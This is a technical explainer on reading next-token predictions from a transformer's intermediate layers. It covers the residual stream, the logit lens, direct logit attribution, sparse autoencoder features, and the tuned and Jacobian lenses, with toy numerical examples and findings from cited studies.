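# Reading next-token predictions from a transformer's early layers with the logit lens and sparse features

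## What the layers of a language model hold, and what it means to read a prediction from them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all are transformers, which compute these probabilities through a stack of layers. A mid-sized model may have 32 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. Ordinarily the model converts only the last layer's result into words. Since about 2020, researchers have also converted the results of earlier layers to see which words already score highest partway up the stack. A *lens* is any procedure that turns an intermediate layer's result into scores over the model's vocabulary, and a *reading* is the ranked list that a lens returns for one layer at one place in the text. *Early layers* are roughly the first third of the stack, though some studies define them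 differently.

Such readings are of interest for safety auditing because they may reveal content that never reaches the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, recommends its own lens for this purpose. Engineers are also interested in them because a model can save computation by stopping at an early layer that already yields the right word. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) calls this early exit.

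### From text to a running sum

The model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The split is often finer than one would guess. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Since a lens ranks tokens, it can show such a word only as a fragment.

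The *embedding matrix*, W_E, holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up each input token's row and uses it as the starting vector at that token's position. Gaperon, the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Its early layers would be the first ten or eleven.

Each layer then makes two additions to the vector at every position. One comes from *attention*, which moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. At the final "of" in the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a head might put most of its weight on the last token of "Colosseum"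 and so carry information about the building forward. Because no head can draw on later positions, only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so readings are usually taken there.

The other addition comes from a *feed-forward layer* (many papers write MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

FFN(x) = g(xW_in)W_out

The matrix W_in turns the vector into a list of numbers that is typically four times as long. The simple nonlinear function g acts on each number separately, and W_out turns the list back into a vector of the original size. The outputs of g are the *neurons*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as having a column of W_in that detects some pattern in the vector and a row of W_out that the layer adds in proportion to how strongly the neuron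 responds.

Neither attention nor the feed-forward layer replaces the vector; both add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their description of transformers on this fact, with *residual stream* as the name for the vector that each position keeps. After layer ℓ, its value is

x_ℓ = x_0 + (a_1 + f_1) + (a_2 + f_2) + … + (a_ℓ + f_ℓ)

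where x_0 is the embedding, and a_k and f_k are the vectors that attention and the feed-forward layer added in layer k. Modern models also rescale the copy of the vector that each layer takes in, but the running sum itself stays as it is. The *state* at a layer and position is the value of this sum there. Whatever layer 3 adds remains in the sum to the top of the stack, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do cancel earlier contributions in this way, perhaps to free up room.

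### From the last state to a probability

After the last layer, the *final normalization* brings the state to a standard size. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ:

Norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

LayerNorm, an older normalization method, also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. Doubling the length of the state vector doesn't change the output of RMSNorm, so only the vector's direction affects the steps after it.

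The *unembedding matrix*, W_U, has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalized state by this matrix gives every token a score, its *logit*. The *softmax* function then converts the logits s_1, s_2, … into probabilities that add up to one:

s = Norm(x_L)W_U

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here x_L is the state after the last layer. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 87, 12 and 1.6 percent. Logits of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax also preserves the order of the logits, so ranking tokens by logit or by probability gives the same list. The ranking alone does not show whether the top token has a probability of 87 percent or 2 percent.

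The model carries out these steps at every position and uses the state at position t to predict the token at position t+1. In the Colosseum prompt, the final state at "city" gives probabilities for the next token, which can be compared with the actual next token, "of". The final state at "of" gives probabilities for the first new token. To produce more text, the software appends the token it picked and runs the model again.

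This offset is easy to overlook in a grid of readings with one column per layer. At the bottom of the stack, the state at "city" holds little more than the identity of that token. At the top, the unembedding matrix can turn the state into a guess about the next token. The state has to change from representing the current token to predicting the next one somewhere between these layers, so a reading of "city" or "cities" from a low layer may only reflect the input.

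Because the last state is a sum, the logits are also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write them with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the embedding. The split is exact if the scaling factor in the final normalization stays fixed at its value from that run. Each term is the component's *direct effect* on the output, the part that passes through no later layer. The *indirect effect* is the part that later layers carry or transform. The distinction matters for early layers because an attention head in layer 3 of a 32-layer model has 29 layers above it that can use its output as input, so its direct effect may be a small share of its influence.

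Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which simply multiplies the token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. Because its output depends only on the current token, the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another, so that "Barack" leads to "Obama". The same product, the embedding's direct effect, is a term in the sum that gives every larger model's output, though there it no longer has to represent those frequencies by itself. A plausible next word in a reading from the lowest layers therefore doesn't prove that the model has used the context.

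### Tied and untied embeddings

The matrices W_E and W_U are the same size, so one matrix can serve as both. In a model with *tied embeddings*, W_U is the transpose of W_E (W_U = W_Eᵀ), whereas a model with *untied embeddings* learns the two separately. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying for the recurrent networks of the time, on the grounds that it improved prediction and reduced the number of parameters.

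That saving matters most in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the embedding matrices make up over 73 percent of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a very small research model, and about 9 percent at 2.8 billion parameters. Today it is mostly smaller models that tie their embeddings. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the tied models, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 among the untied. A model's configuration file usually shows whether its embeddings are tied, which is worth checking before applying a lens.

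Whether a model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices affects what the logit lens is likely to show at low layers. In a tied model, if the input token is "city", its score at the bottom of the stack is, apart from normalization, the dot product of the "city" embedding with itself, which tends to be large. The lowest readings will therefore lean toward the input token. An untied model has no such built-in tendency. In both cases, the unembedding matrix scores possible next tokens and, despite its name, does not undo the embedding.

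### Features and sparse autoencoders

A lens converts the whole state at once, but one can also split the state into parts first and find which tokens each part promotes. Single neurons are often unsuitable as parts because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, even though the function g treats each neuron separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are also unsuitable. One could rotate them all and adjust every matrix to match without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason why the 17th number in the vector should mean anything in particular.

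Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Text has many properties worth tracking, but only a few are present at any one point. A network can therefore give each property its own direction, with tolerable interference between directions. In this arrangement, called *superposition*, each neuron contributes to many directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each property to have its own.

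A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on the states of one layer in order to find such directions. Two equations define it:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the state, and z is a list of feature activations, several times as long as x. If x has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary is eight times that size, z has 32,768 entries. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and the second equation uses the rest to compute x̂, a reconstruction of the state. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes total activation, and λ sets the balance between them. Some error always remains, so the features don't describe all of the state.

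A *feature* is one entry of this dictionary and has two vectors. Its *encoder direction*, a column of W_enc, is used to detect the feature in the state. Its *decoder direction*, a row of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue for considering both, because a feature can be easy to interpret from one and hard to interpret from the other. *Ablation* means removing a feature to see what changes, which can be done by subtracting the decoder direction, multiplied by the feature's activation, from the state. Multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives the feature's *logit weights*, a score for every token. Training doesn't label the features, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

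### Three questions behind one list of tokens

Suppose a lens applied to layer 8 of a 32-layer model, at the last token of the Colosseum prompt, returns "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman", in that order. The list could answer any of three questions, each of which requires different evidence, so it does not by itself show that the model is thinking of Italy.

*What can be recovered from this state?* If a simple function, fitted on many examples, can recover "Italy" from the layer-8 vector, then the vector contains that information, though later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that the same is true of probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to detect some property in a model's states, because a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The tuned lens also measures what can be recovered. It has a matrix and a bias vector for each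 layer, fitted to match the model's final output, so it measures how much of the eventual prediction a map of that kind can recover early on.

The logit lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at layer 8, by applying the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix directly to the layer-8 state. Lincroft and colleagues describe it to beginners as asking what the model would choose if it "had to commit to a prediction right now". But the model never stops at layer 8, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that the vector there is in a form the unembedding matrix can use.

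Not everyone draws the line between recovery and stopping in the same place. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) presents its fitted maps as a form of early exit too, and one can build a system that stops early with such a map attached. But part of that system's answer comes from the map, which the original model does not contain, so it seems safer to treat a tuned-lens reading as evidence of what is recoverable.

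The state's effect on the eventual output depends on the 24 layers still to come. "Italy" may rank first at layer 8 and be gone from the list by layer 12, and the model may depend on something at layer 8 that no lens ranks highly. The Jacobian lens estimates the effect by multiplying the state by the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. Because it uses an average over many texts, it can be wrong about a particular one. A feature's logit weights cover only the direct part of its effect. Ablation tests the effect on a particular text by changing the state and running the remaining layers to see how the output changes.

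*Lagged Coupling* (2026) measures three things separately because the model's arithmetic doesn't force them to agree: what a trained probe can recover from an internal state, how far the correct answer's final logit exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and how much the output changes when the experimenter adds the probe's direction to the state.

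## Reading a layer with the logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The method needs no training because it uses only parts the model already has. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are attempts to correct its faults, which are worst in the early layers.

### The procedure

1. Choose a position in the text and a layer ℓ.
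2. Run the model on the text and save the residual-stream vector x_ℓ at that position after that layer.
3. Apply the model's final normalization to x_ℓ, including its learned weights.
4. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get one logit per token.
5. Sort the tokens by logit to get a ranking, or apply softmax to get probabilities.

In one line:

LogitLens(x_ℓ) = softmax(Norm(x_ℓ)W_U)

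One run of the model produces the states at every layer and position, so it is enough for a whole grid of readings.

Most readings come from the last position, but other positions can also be useful. In Lincroft and colleagues' example prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The next word in the prompt is "is", so this list looks more like facts about the building than a guess at the next word.

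How well the lens works also depends on the prompt. Lincroft and colleagues watched thirteen philosophy graduate students try the lens and concluded that it works best when the continuation is a single predictable token. One student gave the model a list of male and female counterparts that ended with "pilot" and a colon. "Steward" ranked high in several layers, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". When the expected answer has several tokens, researchers often track only the first, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does. This is less informative if many words start with that token.

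Comparing the last layer's reading with the model's output tests whether the code is right. The two must match exactly, because at that layer the five steps are the model's own computation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* checks this for every prompt and specifies applying the normalization only once. Some software libraries return the last state already normalized, so normalizing it again would apply the learned weights twice.

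### A toy model with three tokens

Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens. The columns of W_U are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (0.5, 0.5) for "river". The final normalization is RMSNorm with all learned weights equal to 1.

At some layer, the state is (3, 1). The mean of the squared entries is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so RMSNorm divides the state by √5, or about 2.24, which gives (1.34, 0.45). Each token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the token's column. For "river", the logit is 0.5 × 1.34 + 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.89. After softmax, "the" has the highest probability, 49 percent.

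The next block, say a feed-forward layer, adds (−2, +2) to the state. The new state is (1, 3), and "Paris" now has the highest probability, 49 percent.

| | "the" | "river" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit at state (3, 1) | 1.34 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Probability at state (3, 1) | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Logit at state (1, 3) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| Probability at state (1, 3) | 20% | 31% | 49% |

"River" comes second both times, though nothing specifically promoted it. Its column lies between the other two, so it also scores fairly high whenever either of those tokens is ahead.

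### Whether to normalize

Barez and colleagues write the lens as the product of the state and the unembedding matrix, without the normalization. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) includes the normalization, as do most recent studies. Only the normalized version matches the model's output at the last layer.

Leaving out the division in RMSNorm changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. Without the division, the state (3, 1) gives logits of 3, 2 and 1, and the probability of "the" rises from 49 to 67 percent. A state one tenth as long, (0.3, 0.1), would give "the" only 37 percent, although it points in the same direction. A layer-by-layer plot of probabilities computed this way therefore partly reflects the lengths of the state vectors.

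Leaving out the learned weights can also change the order. If the weights in the toy model were 0.25 and 1, the state (3, 1) would become (0.34, 0.45) and "Paris" would come first. The original plots by nostalgebraist used the vectors after rescaling but before the learned weights, so their readings may differ somewhat from those of a current implementation. Elhage and colleagues point out that such weights can be merged into the neighboring matrix. For the lens, this means multiplying each row of W_U by its weight once, leaving only the division to do for each state.

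### Before or after attention

Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, so the lens can also be applied to the state between the two additions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, applies it just before attention and just before the feed-forward layer to find where the correct answer drops in rank. If the answer ranks high before the feed-forward layer and low after it, the feed-forward layer's addition must have caused the drop.

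Reading only at the end of each layer is enough for an overview. A report should always specify where the state was read, because "layer 8" could refer to the state before, inside or after that layer. Layer numbering also varies. The 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 model run from 0 to 47 in nostalgebraist's plots, while other authors start from 1.

### Which number to report

A full reading has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual display as a grid in which each cell shows the most probable token and one number, which may be a probability, a rank or an entropy.

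Probability is the easiest of these to understand, but it is often of little use in early layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* examines why telling a model not to use a certain word can fail. In the 28-layer model it studies, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero from layer 0 to layer 21, whether or not the model went on to use the word. The probabilities for the two cases diverged only in layers 22 to 27. When the prompt strongly favored the word and the model did use it, the final probability was 0.86 with the instruction and 0.94 without it.

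The prediction may have changed during those 22 layers even though the line stays flat near zero. A token could climb from rank 40,000 to rank 50 and still have a probability well under one percent. The token's rank would show this climb, so it is usually the better measure for early layers. However, rank doesn't show how large a lead is, and a token can rank first with a probability only slightly above the second token's.

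Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy measures how evenly a reading spreads probability across tokens, but not which tokens are most likely. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the toy model, both states have an entropy of 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three tokens, even though their most likely words differ.

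To compare a whole reading with the model's final output, one can use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

Here p is the final output and q is the reading. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they become more different. If (1, 3) is the toy model's final state, the reading at (3, 1) has a divergence of 0.37 bits. The measure is convenient for plotting how a prediction develops, but any difference from the final output counts as error, even if it comes from an intermediate result that the model never outputs. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number, so a report should state the direction.

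### Scoring a single component

The same conversion also gives the direct effect of a single component. This is *direct logit attribution*, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes as an extension of the logit lens to individual attention heads and neurons. If a component added the vector c to the residual stream, its contribution to the logit of token i is

DLA_i(c) = (γ ⊙ c / ρ) · u_i

where γ holds the learned weights of the final normalization, ρ is the root mean square of the final state, and u_i is the token's column in W_U.

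If (1, 3) is the final state in the toy model, ρ is √5. Dividing the block's write, (−2, +2), by ρ gives (−0.89, +0.89), so the block contributes −0.89 to the logit of "the", +0.89 to that of "Paris" and nothing to that of "river". Adding these contributions to the earlier state's logits gives final logits of 1.34 − 0.89 = 0.45 for "the" and 0.45 + 0.89 = 1.34 for "Paris".

The formula divides by the size of the final state, not the size of the component's write. Normalizing the write by itself would give (−1, +1) even if the write were a hundred times smaller. The contributions match the change between the two lens readings here only because (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same length. In a real model the length usually changes from layer to layer, so a component's contribution can differ from the change in the lens's logits.

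Researchers often score a component by how much it favors one token over another. The toy block favors "Paris" over "the" by 1.79. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so researchers can also split its contribution by source position. *Summing Up the Facts* does this for factual recall. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", this split would show how much of a head's support for "Rome" came from the tokens of "Colosseum".

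*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. Each prompt contains twelve labeled examples, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The method measures how much each component contributes to the margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus that of the alternative. The contributions of all components added up to the model's actual margin with a mean error of 0.045. The average margin was 0.68. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 and attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, while the late feed-forward layers subtracted 0.11.

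An intervention showed that layers 21 to 29 matter more than these figures suggest. Replacing the new sentence with one that needed the other label moved the margin by 1.33. When the researchers copied only the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 from the altered run into the original one, the margin moved by 1.10, although the direct contributions of those layers had changed by just 0.36. Heads in these layers collect information about the right label, and heads in the last six layers convert most of it into logits, so direct logit attribution mostly credits the later heads.

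The gap is likely to be larger for early layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that a direct score leaves out the effects of later layers. Later attention heads can amplify or cancel an early head's output, and a later feed-forward layer can turn a vector that doesn't point toward any answer into one that does.

### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

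The 2020 post mainly examined the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its main example was a passage from the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The readings converged gradually on the final output and were often close to it well before the last layer. By the middle layers, the token the model would eventually choose usually ranked near the top.

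Wrong guesses at intermediate layers were often sensible. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model predicted "oregressive", completing "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma, and the actual text continued with "billion". The readings therefore moved toward the model's final prediction, which was not always the actual next token.

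In the very early layers, some readings were nonsense, such as "Garland", and others were shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Some passages skipped one of these stages. The early readings almost never showed the input token, which surprised nostalgebraist. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so reading the embedding before any layer does return the input token. That token stopped being the top reading after a single layer instead of fading gradually as the prediction took over. By KL divergence, the reading after that layer was already closer to the final output than to the input.

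Readers of the post objected that the plots measured only divergence from the final output. KL divergence is not a distance, so a large drop in it doesn't mean the state has moved equally far from the input. When nostalgebraist measured against the input instead, the jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The claim that GPT-2 immediately discards its input was therefore too strong, although the input token does drop out of the top ranks.

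A word's absence from the reading at one position is not evidence that the model has lost it, since another position may hold it. In another example, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". At the position of that prediction, the word ranked low until the last few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", however, the word remained unusually visible in higher layers, so the model had evidently kept it where attention could retrieve it.

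Nobody in the discussion fully explained the jump after the first layer. Nostalgebraist considered whether the state might hold a guess about what usually follows the current token, but found that the earliest readings were nonsense about as often as they were such guesses. One commenter suggested that the jump is natural because the embedding represents a single token, whereas the first layer can bring in context from the whole passage. In a later experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues disabled each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other made almost no difference. This supports the idea that the first layer is special, but it doesn't show what the layer does, so it can't be used to choose between the explanations.

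A few months before the post, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already used the technique, applying BERT's output layer to all of its layers and recovering the input sentence from each. BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 has to turn each token into a prediction of the next one. The input can therefore stay readable throughout BERT even though it does not throughout GPT-2.

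Nostalgebraist's evidence was a small number of passages, mostly judged by eye, in a model that turned out to be unusually easy to read.

### Why the plain lens fails in early layers

Belrose and colleagues describe the lens by what it leaves out. For a state x_ℓ, the model's actual output is

softmax(Norm(x_ℓ + everything that later layers add)W_U)

and the logit lens sets everything that later layers add to zero. The lower the layer, the more this leaves out.

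Zero is a poor substitute for the later additions if they have something in common across texts. Suppose the block in the toy model added (−2, +2) whatever the input was. Earlier layers could then leave this constant shift toward "Paris" out of their own output, because the block would supply it. The lens would give "the" too high a score on every text, even though the full model's output would not have this bias.

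The layers may also use different coordinates. As nostalgebraist pointed out, one could build a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 does but rotates the residual stream at each layer. It would produce the same text, but the logit-lens readings at its intermediate layers would be meaningless. Ordinary training makes layers more likely to keep similar coordinates. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so it can easily leave most of that vector unchanged. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a few large ones.

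These reasons make a shared format likely, but nothing enforces it. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix, while earlier layers can store a concept in whatever direction suits the next computation. If an early layer of the toy model used the first coordinate for "Paris" and a later layer swapped the two coordinates, the lens would read the early state (3, 1) as "the" even though the model already favored "Paris". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the same reason for the logit lens's uninterpretable readings in earlier layers.

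To test whether the format changes, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the states at different layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each entry of the vector varies across texts and which entries vary together. Layer 4 introduced two entries whose variance was so large that they dominated the comparison, but after the researchers removed them, the matrices still became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The final layer often differed sharply from the ones just before it, which is a problem for the lens because the unembedding matrix is trained on the final layer's output. These differences are what one would expect if the coordinates changed, but they don't show where any particular concept went.

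The same study measured how strongly the lens is biased toward some tokens. A single early reading may reasonably differ from the final output, but if the readings are unbiased estimates of that output, each token's average probability over a large body of text should be about the same at every layer. The researchers averaged the readings at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, and found that the KL divergence between these averages and those of the final output was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is about 75 times as large as the other.

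Because of this bias, Belrose and colleagues argue that one can't treat a series of logit-lens readings as a belief that the model revises as it processes the text. Someone who knew which tokens the lens overrates at layer 5 could bet against them and win on average. A token that falls in rank between layers 5 and 20 may do so regardless of the prompt.

Some models give poor readings through much of the stack. On a passage from the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens found nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In 2021, nostalgebraist had tried to improve the readings from GPT-Neo by keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens:

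softmax(Norm(x_ℓ + F_L(x_ℓ))W_U)

Here F_L(x_ℓ) is what the last layer adds when given the early state as input. Belrose and colleagues report that this helped only partly.

The logit lens fails in a different way on BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open models from 2022. In more than half of the layers, the top token is often the input token itself, sometimes with a very high probability for BLOOM. This does not show that the model is predicting a repeat of that token. Tied embeddings can't fully explain the pattern, because GPT-2 also has them and rarely shows it after its first layer.

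The plain logit lens may work unusually well on GPT-2. A 2026 LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, compared it with the Jacobian lens on the two smaller versions of GPT-2 and found that the plain lens did better at 33 of the 34 layers tested. Results from GPT-2, which much of the early work relied on, are therefore a weak guide to how the lens will perform on another model.

Some researchers now avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers, where the readings are legible. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves open what the other layers contain. An unintelligible reading can mean that a layer has not yet formed a prediction, or that the prediction is in a form that the unembedding matrix can't convert. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was at least part of the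 problem. On the same passage, the tuned lens gave plausible predictions at layers where the logit lens gave none.

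## Fitting a map from an early layer to the output: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both multiply the early state by a matrix before applying the logit lens. This should bring the state closer to the form that the unembedding matrix can convert. Each layer has its own matrix, which comes from training in the tuned lens and from averaging derivatives in the Jacobian lens. The two methods often return quite different words for the same state.

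The formulas below treat vectors as columns and multiply them by matrices from the left, as in most papers on these lenses.

### Training a tuned lens

Where the logit lens puts zero for the later layers' additions, Belrose and colleagues first put a constant vector b_ℓ, which can stand in for whatever those layers add on average. They then introduced a matrix A_ℓ, which can correct for a change of coordinates between layer ℓ and the end of the stack:

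TunedLens_ℓ(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓx_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ and leaves the model itself unchanged. If p is the model's final output and q_ℓ is the tuned-lens reading at the same position, training minimizes the average KL divergence between them over a large body of text:

minimize E[D(p ‖ q_ℓ)]

The map is trained to match the model's whole output distribution rather than to predict the next word in the text. If the model gives "Rome" a probability of 60 percent and "Milan" 10 percent, the map's output should match both figures, even if the next word in the text is "Turin". Training this way does not reward the map for learning facts about language that the model itself has not learned.

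The procedure in the 2023 paper was as follows:

1. Take text that resembles the model's pretraining data, preferably a held-out part of it, and cut it into chunks of 2,048 tokens.
2. Set every A_ℓ to the identity matrix and every b_ℓ to zero, so that the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens.
3. Run the model and compute the divergence between its final output and the reading at each layer.
4. Adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ by gradient descent to reduce the divergence.
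5. Repeat for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, then evaluate the lens on separate text.

This comes to about 65 million tokens. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the maps together contain about 537 million numbers. Belrose and colleagues also tried training a new unembedding matrix for each layer. These matrices were much larger than the maps, needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

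In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the actual next token better than the logit lens did, and its bias toward particular tokens was much smaller. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with modestly worse predictions, which fits the idea that the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer.

A tuned lens can also work on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. The researchers trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the lens's divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of conversations there was no significant difference. Someone who already has a tuned lens for a base model may therefore not need to train another for its fine-tuned versions.

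Later work gives a reason for caution when using a tuned lens on early layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the matrix A_ℓ was effectively the identity, and removing b_ℓ made the tuned-lens and logit-lens readings almost the same. The improvement there came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every text and so couldn't reflect anything the model had worked out about a particular one. Anyone using a tuned lens can repeat this check by reading A_ℓx_ℓ without b_ℓ.

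### Averaging derivatives

The same Anthropic paper introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. The lens is based on how small changes to an early state affect the final states. A slight change to the state at layer ℓ and position t will slightly shift the final state at that position, and may also shift the final states at later positions, because attention carries information forward. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of change in the j-th number of the early state.

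There is one such matrix for every pair of positions in every text. The lens uses their average:

J_ℓ = E[∂x_{L,t′} / ∂x_{ℓ,t}]

JacobianLens_ℓ(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(J_ℓx_ℓ)

Here x_{L,t′} is the final state at position t′, and the average covers many prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onward. Gurnee and colleagues average to isolate a state's general tendency to make the model say a word. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that tendency with how the model uses the state in that particular prompt.

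The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens's error in the toy model with swapped coordinates. Suppose the last remaining layer makes the swap by adding (x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂) to the state (x₁, x₂). An early state of (3, 1) then becomes (1, 3), and the model outputs "Paris". Each final number equals the other early number, so the layer's Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (3, 1) by this matrix gives (1, 3), so the Jacobian lens returns "Paris" with a probability of 49 percent, while the logit lens returns "the".

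If the layer instead adds (−2, +2) to every state, (3, 1) again becomes (1, 3). But because the added vector is constant, any small change in the early state produces the same change in the final state. The Jacobian is therefore the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens returns "the". The tuned lens can handle both cases, the first with its matrix and the second with its constant vector.

| What the remaining layer does | Model's output | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Tuned lens |
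|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two coordinates | "Paris" | "the" | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| Adds (−2, +2) to every state | "Paris" | "the" | "the" | "Paris" |

So the Jacobian lens corrects for a change of coordinates, but not for what the later layers add on average.

### Computing the average Jacobian

Standard software for training neural networks can compute the Jacobians by *backpropagation*, which works backward through the layers from a chosen output to find how each intermediate number affects it.

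1. Collect ordinary text. The default is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each.
2. Run the model on one sequence, keeping the intermediate results.
3. Choose one coordinate i of the final state and add up its values over all positions. Backpropagate from this sum to every layer. Since no attention head can draw on later positions, the derivative at position t contains only effects on t and the positions after it.
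4. Average the derivatives over the positions t. This gives row i of the matrix for every layer at once.
5. Repeat for the other coordinates, then average the matrices over all sequences.

For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, fitting takes 4,096 backward passes per sequence, which the software can run in batches. The default of 1,000 sequences would take about four million passes. Once the matrices exist, a reading takes only one more matrix multiplication than a logit-lens reading.

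Much less text seems to be enough. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Jacobian lens computed from ten sequences recovered known intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. More sequences brought only modest gains. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, used 100 sequences for a model that had no public lens, and Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300. Ready-made lenses for some open models are available in *Jacobian Lens*, a folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

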